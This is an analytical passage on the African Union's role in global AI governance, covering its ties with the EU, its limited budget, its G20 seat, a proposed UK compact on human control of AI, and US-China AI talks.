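The European Union is the AU's most likely partner in writing AI rules, since both want to protect rights and both depend on foreign suppliers. Musoni and Mabika argue in *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* that the two could develop a framework together and promote it worldwide. In May 2025, AU and EU ministers committed to aligning their approaches to AI governance. The AU-EU summit in November 2025 produced much less. Musoni and Mabika call its declaration "weak and largely aspirational" and note that it ignored the AU's main policies on AI and data, as well as risks such as biased algorithms and job losses.

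Europe has much more leverage in this partnership. The Lawyers Hub estimates that meeting the AI Act's requirements for a high-risk system initially costs between €193,000 and €330,000. An African start-up that wants to sell such a system in Europe has to pay this regardless of the AU's position on the Act. According to Musoni and Mabika, European companies in Africa sometimes put EU data law ahead of local law. The two sides also disagree about data, as the EU favours cross-border flows with strong protection and many African governments want local control.

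Musoni and Mabika of ECDPM propose test programmes in which African developers could show that their systems meet EU requirements. The Lawyers Hub wants a regular dialogue between African and European data protection authorities and a five-year, $200 million fund for African regulators. The dialogue would cost little and could begin with the 39 existing authorities. It would help the AU more than another summit declaration because regulators could compare actual cases, such as a chatbot that passed its tests in Europe but failed in Hausa.

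In November 2025 the European Commission moved to postpone large parts of the AI Act. This made the law a less certain model for African parliaments, but it also gave them more time to decide which parts they want.

### Budget and staff

The AU does not appear to have published how much it spends on AI. Its AI work belongs to the Information Society Division, part of the Commission's infrastructure and energy department. The Continental AI Strategy acknowledges the division's head, one senior digital policy officer who coordinated the technical team, and contributors from other departments. The division's responsibilities extend well beyond AI. In autumn 2026, it helped run a week-long school on internet governance in Accra, where participants looked for gaps in the Strategy and recommended revising it, according to APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026*.

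By comparison, the EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff. The AU's budget is around $600 million a year. A large part of it goes to peace operations, and foreign partners pay for most of the AU's programmes. With these resources, the AU Commission could not supervise AI companies even if member states gave it the power.

Agreeing on a common position costs much less than enforcement. The AU's position on cyberspace took three rounds of training and two expert meetings, and three foreign governments covered much of the cost. A shortage of money therefore explains the AU's lack of enforcement much better than its lack of an agreed text on AI.

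### The G20 seat

The G20 decides by consensus, so the AU can formally block a declaration just as the United States or China can. But the head of state who speaks for it there changes every February, when the AU gets a new chair.

South Africa's G20 presidency in 2025 was the AU's best opportunity so far to be heard. Musoni and Mabika credit South Africa and the AU with getting *ubuntu*, the idea that people are who they are through others, into the leaders' declaration. Supporters see it as a basis for technology that puts communities before profits. South Africa also promoted an AI for Africa initiative. These gains are modest, since *ubuntu* does not oblige a company or a government to do anything. It is also hard to tell how much came from the AU's seat and how much from South Africa's role as host. The United States, home to the most powerful AI companies, boycotted the summit and so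 did not endorse even the declaration's general language.

The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026, and President Trump said he would not invite South Africa. If he keeps to that, the AU will be the only African member taking part. Its member states met in April to prepare common priorities, according to the African Union's *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026).

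Britain's presidency in 2027 offers the AU a better chance to speak about frontier AI. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and Eswatini's prime minister gave a similar warning in Geneva.

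African institutions have supported human control since 2015, but mostly over weapons or official decisions. The AU has no agreed position on how people should control an AI system that helps to design its successor. It could prepare a short one in about eight months, the time the cyberspace experts needed for theirs, if it left aside the wider questions that have slowed its other work on AI.

Britain wants broad support, which gives the AU some bargaining power. In return for its agreement, the AU could ask for African governments to receive reports of serious incidents, early advice about security weaknesses, and help with testing models in African languages. Meeting these requests would cost less than a data centre, and they belong in a compact about disclosure and independent checks. The main risk is that Washington rejects or weakens the compact, in which case the AU would have spent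 its effort on a text that does little to restrain the leading developers.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which build most frontier AI, have also begun direct talks on AI that include no African state. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

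If the United States and China agreed to limit the most dangerous AI capabilities, Africans would be safer even if no African government had taken part in the negotiations. No agreement among the other members of the G20 could protect them as much.

But the two governments will look after their own interests first. A channel between them is meant to prevent a crisis between rivals, and nothing made public so far requires either to warn a third country whose power grid is at risk. They might also agree to restrict powerful open models, which African developers use heavily, without asking what those developers would do instead. If the talks fail, each side may press African governments harder to choose its cloud services and chips.

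Other countries have changed an agreement drafted by two superpowers before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons to a committee in Geneva, where Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria had seats. Countries without nuclear weapons, with Mexico especially active, won stronger provisions on disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology. They had this influence because the treaty was useless unless they joined it. An American-Chinese agreement on frontier AI may not need other signatories, at least while nobody else can build such systems. But the AU will sit with both countries in the G20 in 2027, and could ask them there to share warnings of serious incidents with governments outside their channel.
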